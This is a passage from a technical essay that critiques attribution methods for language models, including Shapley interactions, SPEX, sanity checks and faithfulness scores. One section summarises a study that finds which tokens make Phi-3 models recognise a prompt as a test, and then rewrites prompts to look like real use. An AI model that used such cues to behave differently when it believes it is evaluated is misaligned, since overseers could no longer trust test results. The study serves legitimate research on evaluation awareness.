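Heatmaps alone explained most failures on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Across IFEval, MATH and EvalPlus, they failed to explain 23 of 57 cases and explained the other 34. In the first round, heatmaps or graphs explained a total of 35 of 56 cases. The two totals come from different stages, so the comparison is rough, but the graphs appear to have added few explanations.

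In one case where a graph did help, the model had repeated a request word for word, as instructed, and should then have answered it. Instead it began repeating the next instruction, which starts with "First". The heatmap showed strong influence in both directions. The graph showed that the correct continuation was slightly ahead at layer 16, before the influence of "First" overtook it in later layers. Errors on MATH were harder to explain. For example, after writing that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, a model chose 0 as the next digit instead of 1, and highlighting tokens doesn't show how it calculated the power.

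The most common cause was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant token. Giving too much weight to irrelevant tokens, which is closer to non-literal influence, was also a substantial cause, especially in EvalPlus and GAIA2. In one coding task, the fragment "(a" from the function's definition pushed the model towards the wrong code.

The selection of cases favours attribution. Tan and colleagues excluded most failures, usually because they found no single replacement token that would have corrected the answer. Deciding what counts as an explanation also requires judgement. In the first round, annotators agreed on 71% of the IFEval cases, 50% of the MATH cases and 47% of the EvalPlus cases. After they discussed their criteria, agreement on EvalPlus rose to 88%.

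The failures also seem to have been quite localised. In 60 cases, Tan and colleagues masked the top-ranked tokens until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took 1.7 tokens on average with AttnLRP and 3.7 with plain gradients, so the LRP ranking was clearly better here. They also count AttnLRP's more concentrated attribution as an advantage, since ten tokens received 52% of the total, against 44% for gradients. That is reasonable when two tokens decide the answer, but such a concentrated heatmap would be wrong for a prompt in which hundreds of words contribute equally.

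### Averaging over many prompts

An effect too small to see in one prompt may show up across many, because averaging over prompts reduces noise, as averaging over token orders does for Shapley values. If a token adds 0.02 to a score on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between prompts, averaging over 400 prompts gives a standard error of 0.005, a quarter of the effect.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, looked for the words that lead a model to classify a prompt as a test. They had Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium classify 300 prompts as coming from an evaluation or from real use. Some of the test-like prompts had multiple-choice brackets, and others had artificial names such as "Exampleville". The researchers applied Integrated Gradients to the difference between the two answers' logits, with a zero baseline and 50 steps.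 They then combined each token's scores across the prompts and dropped tokens that appeared fewer than three times.

In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution, mostly through formatting such as multiple-choice markers. In Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%. Singh and Chaudhary conclude that the larger model draws on the context as a whole. That is plausible, but noise also spreads attribution over many tokens, and the study doesn't measure how much noise remains after pooling. For a token that appears only three times, averaging reduces random variation by a factor of just 1.7.

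Pooling can't correct a systematic error either. If saturation gives a token a score of 0.00009 in every prompt, the average is still 0.00009. Pooling also requires the same tokens to recur and affect the output in the same direction. Multiple-choice brackets do, but ten ornate words may never appear together in another story, so they can be pooled only after being grouped under a label such as "ornate". Singh and Chaudhary took a step toward this by using a language model's sentence embeddings to sort the top tokens from their analysis into themes, such as "sterile interrogative syntax".

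They used the resulting dictionary to guide another model in rewriting 200 prompts that had seemed like tests. The rewriting changed the answer to "deployment" for 59.5% of the prompts on Phi-3 Mini and 48.0% on Phi-3 Medium. But they also told the rewriting model to replace generic names, remove test-like phrases and imitate workplace messages, so the changed answers don't show that the highest-scoring tokens were responsible.

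## Can interaction methods find large groups of tokens?

All the scores so far are for single tokens. Interaction methods also score groups of tokens, so they might show that the ten letters of the LIGHTHOUSE poem have an effect only together, while the separate effects of the ten animals add up.

The smallest group is a pair. Take two tokens i and j and a set S that contains neither. Their interaction in the presence of S is

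v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

The interaction is zero if adding j makes the same difference whether or not i is there. Suppose a model that rates film reviews gives "Her acting never fails to impress" a score of 2. With only one of the words "never" and "fails", the score is −1, and with neither it is 0. The interaction is 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 4. Each word alone lowers the score by 1, but together they raise it by 2. Shapley values split that rise and give each word +1, as if both were words of praise. Kang and colleagues describe the same mistake in single-token methods.

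### Scores for pairs

The interaction of two tokens depends on which other tokens are present, so an index has to average it over many sets S of other tokens. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) add the tokens in random order and compute each pair's interaction given the tokens that came before both. They then average over all orders, much as Shapley values do. Each single token also gets a score, the change in v when it is added to an empty prompt. The pair and single-token scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

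*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) uses regression to choose scores for single tokens and pairs so that, for every set S, the scores inside S add up to v(S) as closely as possible. The match must be exact for the empty and the full prompt. If only single tokens get scores, the result is the ordinary Shapley value.

For the test cases, the two indices give these scores:

| Pattern over ten tokens | Shapley-Taylor, single token | Shapley-Taylor, pair | Faith-Shap, single token | Faith-Shap, pair |
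|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Threshold, k = 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.345 | −0.055 |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.006 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 0 | 0.022 | −0.145 | 0.055 |
| Parity | 1 | −0.222 | 0.273 | −0.061 |

Shapley-Taylor distinguishes the animal list from the thresholds, which single-token Shapley values could not do. But it gives the ornate story and the poem the same scores. With any threshold from 2 to 10, adding a single token to an empty prompt has no effect, and each of the 45 pairs gets an equal share of the whole shift. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive both results, one for a vote that needs half the tokens and one for a function that needs all of them, and they consider it reasonable to attribute a vote entirely to interactions.

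Faith-Shap distinguishes all five patterns. For a threshold of k among ten tokens, the score for each pair is (2k − 11)/165, so a reader who already knew that the pattern was a threshold among interchangeable tokens could work out k. Otherwise, the scores are hard to interpret. For example, each letter of LIGHTHOUSE gets −0.145, although adding a letter never lowers the output. These negative scores only offset the scores of the 45 pairs, which add up to about 2.5.

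Tsai and colleagues criticise Shapley-Taylor for scoring single tokens only against an empty prompt. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person contributes 1, and each pair loses 0.2 through friction, so the full team achieves 11 − 0.2 × 55 = 0. Shapley-Taylor gives every person and every pair a score of 0. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.19, close to the 1 and −0.2 used to build the example.

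Neither index is limited to pairs, but the number of groups of size d grows roughly as n to the power d. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, 166 million triples and 8 trillion groups of five. Computing Shapley-Taylor exactly also requires v for every subset. For longer texts, Dhamdhere and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to pick a few influential words and studied interactions only among those. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also recommends working with a small set of salient inputs. Selecting words first makes sense for negation, but if hundreds of words have equally faint effects, it discards most of the words whose interactions the method is supposed to find.

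### Do pair scores match known structure?

An early test of these methods used artificial languages, in which the rules determine which symbols must interact. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) trained small neural networks to distinguish valid strings from slightly corrupted ones until the networks made no mistakes. One language required the first two symbols to be identical, and another required two kinds of brackets to nest correctly. The researchers then scored how highly each method ranked the pairs of symbols that the rules connect, where 1 means always first and about 0.5 is chance.

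The scores depended heavily on what replaced the missing brackets. With a vector of zeros, Shapley-Taylor scored 0.58, and simply removing both brackets of a pair scored 0.68. With the other kind of bracket, so that "(" became "[", both methods scored almost exactly 1. But that replacement works because it was designed for this language, and ordinary prose has no obvious equivalent.

Jumelet and Zuidema then applied the methods to RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained to judge whether English sentences are grammatical. They compared the interactions with the links a parser draws between words, such as the link between a verb and its subject. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.76, and the zero vector was now among the better replacements. The methods may have failed here, or the model may have relied less on such links than the researchers expected, but the experiment can't distinguish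 between these explanations.

*Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure* (Singhvi, Misra and colleagues, 2025) applied Shapley-Taylor to pairs of inputs in text and speech models. In models that predict the next word, the strength of interaction between two words correlated with how close they were in the sentence's syntax. The words of idioms, whose meaning is not the sum of their parts, also interacted. In speech models, interactions were stronger where a consonant was likely to change the sound of a neighbouring vowel. Pair scores therefore seem to capture how nearby words combine, which is useful for "never fails" but is little help with ten ornate words in ten different sentences.

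### How SPEX searches for larger groups

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX to find groups of up to about five words in prompts of up to about 1,000 words without listing every group. It assumes that only a few small groups matter. Its search procedure comes from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal.

SPEX first represents each masked prompt as a string of bits, with 1 for a word that stays and 0 for a word that a placeholder replaces. For "Her acting never fails to impress", the string 110111 masks "never". The value function can then be written exactly as

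v(m) = sum over all groups T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of words of T that stay in m)

Each term is a parity function, equal to +1 if an even number of the group's words stay and −1 if an odd number do. This expansion is a Fourier transform and, up to signs, the same one Boix-Adsera and Tessler used to measure interactions in their animal lists. The groups that matter are those with large coefficients F(T), so the task is to find these few among 2ⁿ.

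SPEX chooses its masks to make this possible. It draws eight random bit strings and combines them in every possible way, which gives 2⁸ = 256 masks. It runs the model on all of them and computes a small Fourier transform of the 256 outputs. The transform produces 256 sums, or bins, and each group's coefficient falls into exactly one. If few coefficients are large, many bins will contain just one large coefficient, but we don't yet know which group it belongs to.

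To identify the group, SPEX repeats the 256 runs with certain words flipped in every mask, so that they are kept where they were masked before and masked where they were kept. This reverses the sign of F(T) if T contains an odd number of flipped words. Suppose only one of eight words, numbered 0 to 7, matters. One round flips words 4 to 7, another flips words 2, 3, 6 and 7, and a third flips the odd-numbered words. If a reversed sign counts as 1 and an unchanged sign as 0, the three results give the word's number in binary. For groups of several words, SPEX chooses the flips using a BCH code, a standard error-correcting code, and a decoder identifies the group from the pattern of signs.

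SPEX uses three different sets of eight random strings. Once the decoder has identified a group in one set, SPEX subtracts that group's coefficient from the matching bins in the other two. This may leave another group alone in its bin, where the decoder can identify it too. The process repeats until the decoder finds no new groups.

The groups found this way form a surrogate, a short formula that predicts the model's output for any mask. From it we can compute Shapley values, Banzhaf values and interaction indices without running the model again. Only groups with an odd number of tokens contribute to a Shapley value, which explains why the ten quotation marks in the Shapley section, a group of even size, each score zero.

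The number of runs is approximately

3 × 256 × t × log₂ n

where t is the size of the largest group that the decoder can handle. Kang and colleagues set t to 5, which gives about 38,000 runs for 1,000 words. Their actual design for prompts of 974 to 1,992 words takes 43,008. That is a lot for one explanation, but tiny compared with 8 trillion groups of five.

### What SPEX found

To test the surrogate, Kang and colleagues masked random words and measured how much of the variation in the model's output the surrogate predicted (R²). For film reviews of more than 1,000 words, R² was 0.71 for SPEX and 0.59 for the best methods that score single words. For HotpotQA questions with 64 to 127 sentences, the figures were 0.63 and 0.53. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-sentence interaction was among exactly the three sentences that annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

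Another example is a modified version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley. Here the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini still rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley", while SPEX found a harmful interaction among four words: "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to the original puzzle. If so, the influence comes from the text's resemblance to a familiar one and is spread over several words, so the group of four describes it better than any single word does.

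The surrogates for the longest reviews contained only 82 terms on average. Even if each term involved five different words, more than half of a 1,024-word review would appear in none of them. The remaining words may have no effect, or their effects may be too small for SPEX to detect, and an R² of 0.71 is consistent with either explanation.

Scoring sentences instead of words lets interaction methods cover larger groups of tokens, as it does for random removals, because five sentences can contain a hundred words.

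### ProxySPEX and its savings

Tens of thousands of runs are impractical for large models. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number by about a factor of ten by using smaller groups to find larger ones. This works because strongly interacting groups tend to contain smaller groups that also interact strongly. When they left out one member at a time from each of the strongest interactions on film reviews and image captions, the remaining group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time.

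ProxySPEX starts with ordinary random masks and fits gradient-boosted trees to the model's outputs. Gradient-boosted trees are small decision trees fitted in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. A tree might first split the masks by whether "never" stays, and then split each branch by whether "fails" stays. An exact procedure then converts the trees into Fourier coefficients. ProxySPEX keeps the largest and, if it helps, re-estimates them with a regression. About 200 coefficients were enough for film reviews and image captions.

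On four datasets with dozens to hundreds of inputs each, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output about 15% to 25% better than a linear fit with a sparsity penalty. With the same limited number of runs, SPEX often did no better than the linear fit. Time fell by a factor of about three for film reviews and five for captions, less than the number of runs did, because fitting the trees also takes time.

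Fitting a tree involves picking the first split before the rest of the group has been identified, so it relies on single words having some effect of their own. Butler and colleagues confirmed this with an artificial function made of ten random groups of five inputs, where smaller groups had no effect and the trees did poorly.

### Are the test cases sparse?

SPEX needs the influence to involve few groups, each small. The test cases show that these are separate requirements. The next table gives the number of non-constant Fourier terms in each formula and the share of the variance under random masking that comes from groups of up to five tokens. The last column refers to the Möbius transform, an alternative expansion in which a group's term counts only if all its tokens are kept.

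| Pattern over ten tokens | Fourier terms | Variance from groups of up to five | Möbius terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 10 | 100% | 10 |
| Threshold, k = 1 | 1,023 | 62% | 1,023 |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 1,023 | 84% | 386 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 1,023 | 62% | 1 |
| Parity | 1 | 0% | 1,023 |

The animal list is easy because its ten terms each involve one animal. But additive influence is no longer sparse when enough tokens contribute. If 1,000 words contribute equally, 1,000 equal terms share 256 bins, about four to a bin. Hardly any bin would contain only one term, so SPEX with its usual settings would find only a small fraction of them. A plain linear fit would do better. Keeping only 200 terms, as in the ProxySPEX tests, would discard four fifths of the influence even if the trees estimated every term correctly.

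The ornate story resembles a majority vote among tokens. When many tokens vote, about 64% of the variance in the result comes from single tokens. Triples contribute another 11%, but with 1,000 tokens that share is spread across 166 million coefficients, all far too small to find. A surrogate would therefore look much like an additive one, with single-token terms and a substantial error, and would not reveal the threshold.

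The misspelling rate also looks almost additive. If words are deleted at random from the cough message, single words account for about 85% of the variance, with positive terms for the four misspelled words and negative terms for the other six. The surrogate would predict the output well even though nothing in it corresponds to a rate.

Parity is as sparse as possible because it has only one coefficient, but that coefficient involves all ten quotation marks, and the decoder only finds groups of up to five. Raising t to 10 could let it find this group with about twice as many runs, but one would have to suspect a group that large beforehand. ProxySPEX uses smaller groups to find larger ones, and parity has no smaller groups.

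The Fourier transform is an awkward way to describe the LIGHTHOUSE poem. All 1,024 coefficients, including the constant, have the same size, 1/1,024, with a minus sign for groups that contain an odd number of letters. The Möbius transform needs only one term, for all ten letters together. There are algorithms for finding sparse Möbius terms, and *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* gives the complexity of one as proportional to nK log n for K important interactions. It also reports that in language models a few interactions are large and most are close to zero.

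Kang and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Fourier transform, because an earlier algorithm based on the Möbius transform amplified noise and failed in practice. The Möbius term for ten tokens adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs. If each output has an independent random error of size e, the error of the term is about 32e. A Fourier coefficient averages the same outputs, so its error is about e/32. The Möbius transform is also not always shorter. For parity it has 1,023 terms, with magnitudes as large as 512, although the output is always 0 or 1. The job application example would need another expansion, in which a group counts if at least one of its tokens stays.

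A better expansion doesn't help much if the masks rarely show the effect. If each word has a one-half chance of being kept, all ten letters of the acrostic remain in about one mask out of 1,024. Of the 43,008 masks that SPEX uses for a long prompt, only about 42 would leave the acrostic intact, and about the same number would remove all ten dialect words from the job application. If other words contribute a variance of 0.1 to the output, missing the acrostic lowers R² by only about 0.01. Masks that keep 95% of the words would leave the acrostic intact about 60% of the time, but they would make the effect of the dialect words even harder to detect.

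### Do transformers learn such patterns?

One can argue that parity is a mathematician's example and that language models are unlikely to behave that way, and there is good theory to support this. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) studies the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, using a measure called average sensitivity. For a function with two possible outputs, this is the number of input bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time, averaged over all possible inputs. For parity of n bits it is n, since every flip changes the output. For a majority vote it grows only as the square root of n, and for a function that returns the first bit it is 1.

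"Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that a transformer can compute a highly sensitive function of a long input only if its parameters are very finely tuned. Small random changes to those parameters usually make the function much less sensitive. Training adjusts parameters gradually, so it is unlikely to reach such a solution, and a solution that works for short inputs tends to fail on longer ones. This supports the assumption behind SPEX. A function's average sensitivity equals the sum of its squared Fourier coefficients, each multiplied by the size of its group, so a function with low average sensitivity can't have much weight on large groups.

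The experiments agree with the theory. Hahn and Rofin trained small transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits. The fine-tuning problem grew steadily with input length for parity but hardly at all for majority, the first bit or the mean. They also generated random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs. The transformers' answers on the unseen inputs made the function less sensitive than the real one.

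*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) bounds the errors that a transformer makes on new inputs. The central part of the bound grows in proportion to the number of Fourier terms and to the cube of the size of the largest group, so it is lower for the sparse functions of small groups that SPEX looks for. The result assumes an idealised training process that finds solutions at least as simple and stable as one constructed by hand.

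Several things weaken the reply. Transformers learn parity well when it depends on only a few positions in a long input, and ten quotation marks in a long prompt may be such a case. The difficulty disappears when the model can write down intermediate results, because each step then depends on few inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh find that their bound for parity grows linearly with input length if the model reasons step by step, and exponentially if it doesn't. Hahn and Rofin's theorems are about very long inputs and encoders, which read text in both directions, while chatbots use decoders, which read from left to right.

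More importantly, low average sensitivity rules out parity but not the other patterns that SPEX misses. Over ten tokens, the average sensitivity is 10 for parity and about 2.5 for the ornate story, but only 0.02 for both the LIGHTHOUSE poem and the job application. In nearly all of the 1,024 subsets, changing one token makes no difference to either. The poem is extremely sensitive only when all or nearly all of its letters are present. Those few subsets barely affect the average, but they include the complete prompt, which is the one that needs explaining.

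## Do sanity checks and faithfulness scores expose a failure?

When an attribution method misses an influence, it still gives every token a score, and the user cannot tell from the scores that anything is missing. Researchers therefore test the methods themselves. In sanity checks, they alter the model and measure whether the scores change. To compute faithfulness scores, they alter the input and compare the model's response with what the attributions predict.

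### Randomising weights and labels

The best-known sanity checks concern images, where the scores form a heatmap over the pixels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) suspected that some convincing heatmaps depend only on the picture. An edge detector, which outlines objects without using any model, produces very similar images.

Weight randomisation replaces a network's learned weights with random numbers, usually one layer after another from the output to the input, and recomputes the heatmap at each step. Label randomisation shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a new network until it has memorised more than 95% of them. That network hasn't learned what a shoe looks like, for example. If the heatmap stays the same in either case, it can't be showing what the original network learned.

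Guided Backprop is a gradient method that discards negative values on its way back through the network. Its attribution maps hardly changed when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights, and neither did those of its variant, Guided GradCAM. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, so those methods passed the test. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after several blocks of layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation between the original and new signed scores fell to zero almost at once. Both methods multiply a gradient by the input, so the shape of the picture remains visible even when the gradient is noise.

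This seems to be less of a problem for text. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran both checks on BERT, a 2018 language model they had trained to classify film reviews. After they randomised the model's weights, the median similarity between the new Integrated Gradients scores and the originals was about zero. A token's score is a sum over the dimensions of its embedding, and the researchers think the effects of multiplying by the input largely cancel in that sum. Few such checks seem to have been run on language models, and BERT is a small classifier, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to current chatbots.

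### What a failed check means

The 2018 results depended partly on the choice of images. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only object, so even a random network may respond mostly to it. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) added a rectangle or circle to such pictures and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each trained network and gave a different heatmap for a random network. Both it and plain gradients passed, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

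Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change under randomisation. Pure noise scores close to the best possible result, because two noisy heatmaps never resemble each other. An accurate heatmap should also stay partly the same when only the later layers are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to a patch of lake, no later layer can, so the lake should get a low score both before and after randomisation. In tests that covered parts of the image and measured the change in output, Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP clearly beat plain gradients, gradient × input and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backprop had done worse than all three under randomisation.

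New methods can still fail the check. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, split an image network into two networks without negative weights and apply LRP to the pair. When they randomised the last three layers of VGG16, the rank correlation between the old and new heatmaps was at least 0.999, compared with 0.10 for Integrated Gradients. They attribute this to the lack of negative weights, which lets signals grow so large that changes in the last layers barely matter. Yet the best version of the method put its highest score on the pictured object in 87% of images, compared with 68% for ordinary LRP, so a method can find the object without showing why the network chose its label.

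Even in this case, one of the three similarity measures, which compares local brightness and contrast, fell to about 0.5. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image classifiers, shows more clearly how much the choice of measure matters. One method's heatmaps before and after full randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests that almost nothing changed. But their top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about what chance would produce.

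### Passing while missing the cue

Leave-one-out passes both sanity checks even though it misses all ten dialect words in the job application, giving each a score of 0. Its scores change if we randomise the model's weights, because deleting a word then changes the output by some arbitrary amount. They should also change if we train the model on shuffled labels, because the model then responds to whatever words helped it memorise those labels.

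Plain gradients can pass too, although they are almost zero for the ten votes when the output is saturated. Even a program that draws new random scores for every model would pass. The checks can catch a method that highlights rare words or names whatever the model has learned. But a method's scores can depend on the model and still measure the wrong thing, and randomisation doesn't test for that.

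### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the output as tokens are removed one by one, highest score first. If the ranking is good, the output should drop early. An insertion curve starts from an empty prompt and adds tokens in the same order, so with a good ranking the output should rise early.

The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) condenses such a curve into one number. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, define it as the average drop in output over all n steps:

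AOPC = (1/n) × sum over i from 1 to n of [ v(N) − v(N without the first i tokens in the order) ]

Comprehensiveness is the AOPC when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, and lower is better because removing unimportant tokens should have little effect. Both depend only on the order of the tokens, not on the size of their scores.

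For ten interchangeable tokens, the order makes no difference either:

| Pattern over ten tokens | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| One decisive token, ranked first | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Additive | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Threshold, k = 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Parity | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Every row except the first holds for any ranking. If one method correctly gives each of the ten animals 0.1, and another gives "hornet" 0.91 and the rest 0.01 each, both score 0.55. In the threshold cases the score is always k/10, so it depends on how the model combines the tokens, not on the attribution method. A user who didn't know this might blame the method for the 0.1 on the job application or credit it for the 1.0 on the LIGHTHOUSE poem.

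Edin and colleagues use two additive models of four features to show that the scores have the same bias toward concentrated influence. The feature weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. When all four features are present, these weights are the correct attributions. Yet comprehensiveness, where higher is better, is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second, and sufficiency, where lower is better, is 0.50 and 0.35. The second model scores better on both only because most of its output comes from one feature.

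A perfect ranking can also hide how much influence a method misses. If one word in a prompt adds 0.2 to the output and 80 other words add 0.01 each, a method that gives the first word 0.2 and the rest 0 misses 80% of the influence. But it still gets the best possible comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores, because it ranks the strongest word first and the order of the other 80 doesn't matter.

### Normalising by the best and worst order

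The highest attainable AOPC depends on the model. Edin and colleagues studied twelve small language models trained on tasks such as classifying reviews. On the same dataset, the highest attainable score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 might be nearly perfect for the first model and quite poor for the second. They found eleven studies in leading conferences and journals that had compared AOPC across models without accounting for this difference.

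Their correction, normalised AOPC, rescales each score between the lowest and highest that any order of tokens can reach:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

Both four-feature models then get a comprehensiveness of 1, as they should. The correction can also change which real models appear to have the most faithful explanations.

For ten exactly equal animals, however, the highest and lowest scores are both 0.55, and the formula becomes 0/0. If five animals contribute 0.11 each and five contribute 0.09, the highest and lowest scores are 0.575 and 0.525. Normalising stretches this range to 0 to 1, so a method that puts the five weaker animals first gets 0, the worst possible score, for a mistake that lowers its score before normalising by only 0.05.

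Finding the limits is also hard. An exact search tries every order, which is practical only for texts of up to about twelve words. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which builds orders one token at a time and keeps only the most promising ones. They widen the search until the limits stop changing, which took 1,000 candidate orders at each step for one dataset.

Redundancy could easily mislead such a search. Suppose a prompt contains the ten dialect words and 190 others that have no effect. Removing up to nine words leaves the output unchanged, so these removals don't distinguish the dialect words from the rest. Removing all ten dialect words first gives the true upper limit of about 0.95, but the search may settle on a much lower limit and stay there even as it widens. The normalised score would then be too high in the same kind of prompt where leave-one-out fails.

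### Keeping the same amount of text

Some faithfulness scores use the size of the attributions as well as their order. Soft-NS, for example, keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It sets the embeddings of the other tokens to zero and measures how close the model's next-token probabilities stay to the originals. Soft-NC instead removes each token with that probability and measures how far the output moves.

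Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that methods with higher average scores keep more text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept about 80 words on average and got 0.132 on Soft-NS, while Integrated Gradients kept 18 words and got 0.089, so the random scores appeared to be the better explanation.

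Their correction raises every score to the same power α, chosen so that the average keeping probability equals a target π. They repeat the test with π from 0.05 to 0.95. If the right few tokens are enough for the answer, the corrected Soft-NS should be high even when π is small. If the evidence is spread widely, it should rise only as more of the text is kept. The shape of the curve can distinguish compact evidence from broad evidence, which a single AOPC value cannot do.

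For the animal list, the average output is π regardless of the scores a method gives the animals. The curve would show that the influence is spread out, but not whether the method's scores reflected this. A slow rise can also mean that the method ranked the tokens badly.

That ambiguity affects the real results, where most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan say it is unclear whether the models needed that much context or the methods ranked the wrong tokens highest. Averaged over five datasets, random scores also beat at least two established methods on the corrected Soft-NC for each of the two main models. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, came first on that metric for both models, which they take as a sign that it covers broad evidence well. But they designed it to produce evenly graded scores, which suit the metric, and on one model it led the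 next method by only 0.520 to 0.517.

More generally, Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which attribution method is the most faithful.

### How well can any list of scores do?

So far, a low score could mean that a better method exists. For some patterns, no list of single-token scores can predict every deletion. You, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Sum-of-Parts*, study how large the errors must be. For a set S of tokens, they compare the sum of the scores with the real effect of removing or inserting the set:

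deletion error = | v(N) − v(N without S) − sum of the scores in S |

insertion error = | v(S) − v(∅) − sum of the scores in S |

They add up the errors over every possible S. Their simplest example is a product of n features that are each 0 or 1. The product is 1 only if every feature is present, as in the LIGHTHOUSE poem.

For the poem, removing one letter has the same effect as removing ten, so no fixed score per letter can match both. The best compromise gives each letter about 0.2. That predicts a drop of 0.2 for one missing letter and 2 for ten, but the true drop is 1 in both cases. The total error over the 1,023 possible deletions is 251.

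The paper proves that, for any number of features, solving a linear program gives a lower limit on the total deletion error. The researchers computed this limit for 2 to 20 features and fitted a curve that nearly doubles with each added feature, but it is only a conjecture that the limit grows exponentially in general.

For this simple product, the minimum total error can also be calculated directly. With an even number of features n, it is C(n, n/2) − 1, where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of them. This gives 1 for two features, 251 for ten and 184,755 for twenty, so the total grows almost exponentially. But the number of possible deletions grows even faster, and the average error per deletion falls from 0.33 to 0.25 to 0.18. The paper takes the growth in total error as evidence that single-feature scores can't model high-dimensional data, but the growth is better explained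 by adding up errors over many more subsets.

For insertion, by contrast, if every letter of the poem scores 0, the only error is 1, from inserting all ten letters. You et al. prove that this total holds for products of any length, then turn to a sum of two products whose features form three equal parts. One product uses the first and second parts, and the other uses the second and third. Here too they prove a lower limit on the total insertion error and conjecture exponential growth from a fitted curve, which rises by about 22% per feature and fits less closely. Even so, with 12 features, scores of zero give a total error of only 32 over 4,095 insertions, an average of less than 0.01.

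An explanation that nothing matters can therefore look almost perfect. The next table gives the average error over all 1,023 nonempty sets when every token gets its Shapley value of 0.1, and when every token gets 0:

| Pattern over ten tokens | Deletion, scores of 0.1 | Deletion, scores of 0 | Insertion, scores of 0.1 | Insertion, scores of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
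| Threshold, k = 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Threshold, k = 6 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Threshold, k = 10 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

For the job application, the ten zeros score very well on deletion error, although the dialect words cause the whole shift. The zeros correctly predict no change for every deletion except the one that removes all ten words. The zeros score badly on insertion error, because adding any dialect word to an empty prompt has the full effect. The reverse is true for the poem, so evaluating a method with both kinds of error is much safer than relying on one.

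Scores for groups can remove the error. You et al. prove that if a function is a sum of m products of different groups of features, m group scores are enough to predict the effect of every deletion and insertion. The poem needs one group of ten letters with a score of 1. But the job application has 1,023 terms when written as a sum of products, so the theorem only guarantees that 1,023 groups are enough for perfect predictions. It also doesn't provide a way to find the groups in a real prompt.

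### Comparing a score with random rankings

A faithfulness score is easier to interpret next to the scores of random rankings and of the best ranking a search can find. If another ranking scores much better than the method's, the method has put the wrong tokens first. If all the rankings score nearly the same, we can't use the test to judge the method. The tokens may be interchangeable, or they may have no effect. The difference between v(N) and v(∅) shows which, except in cases like parity.

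If a ranking clearly beats random ones, some of its top tokens matter, but much of the influence may still lie elsewhere, as in the prompt with one strong word and 80 weak ones. One can check by removing the top tokens and measuring how much of the original shift remains. If most of it does, either the highlighted words are only a small part of the explanation, or the other words can produce the shift on their own.

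## What do tests with a planted signal show?

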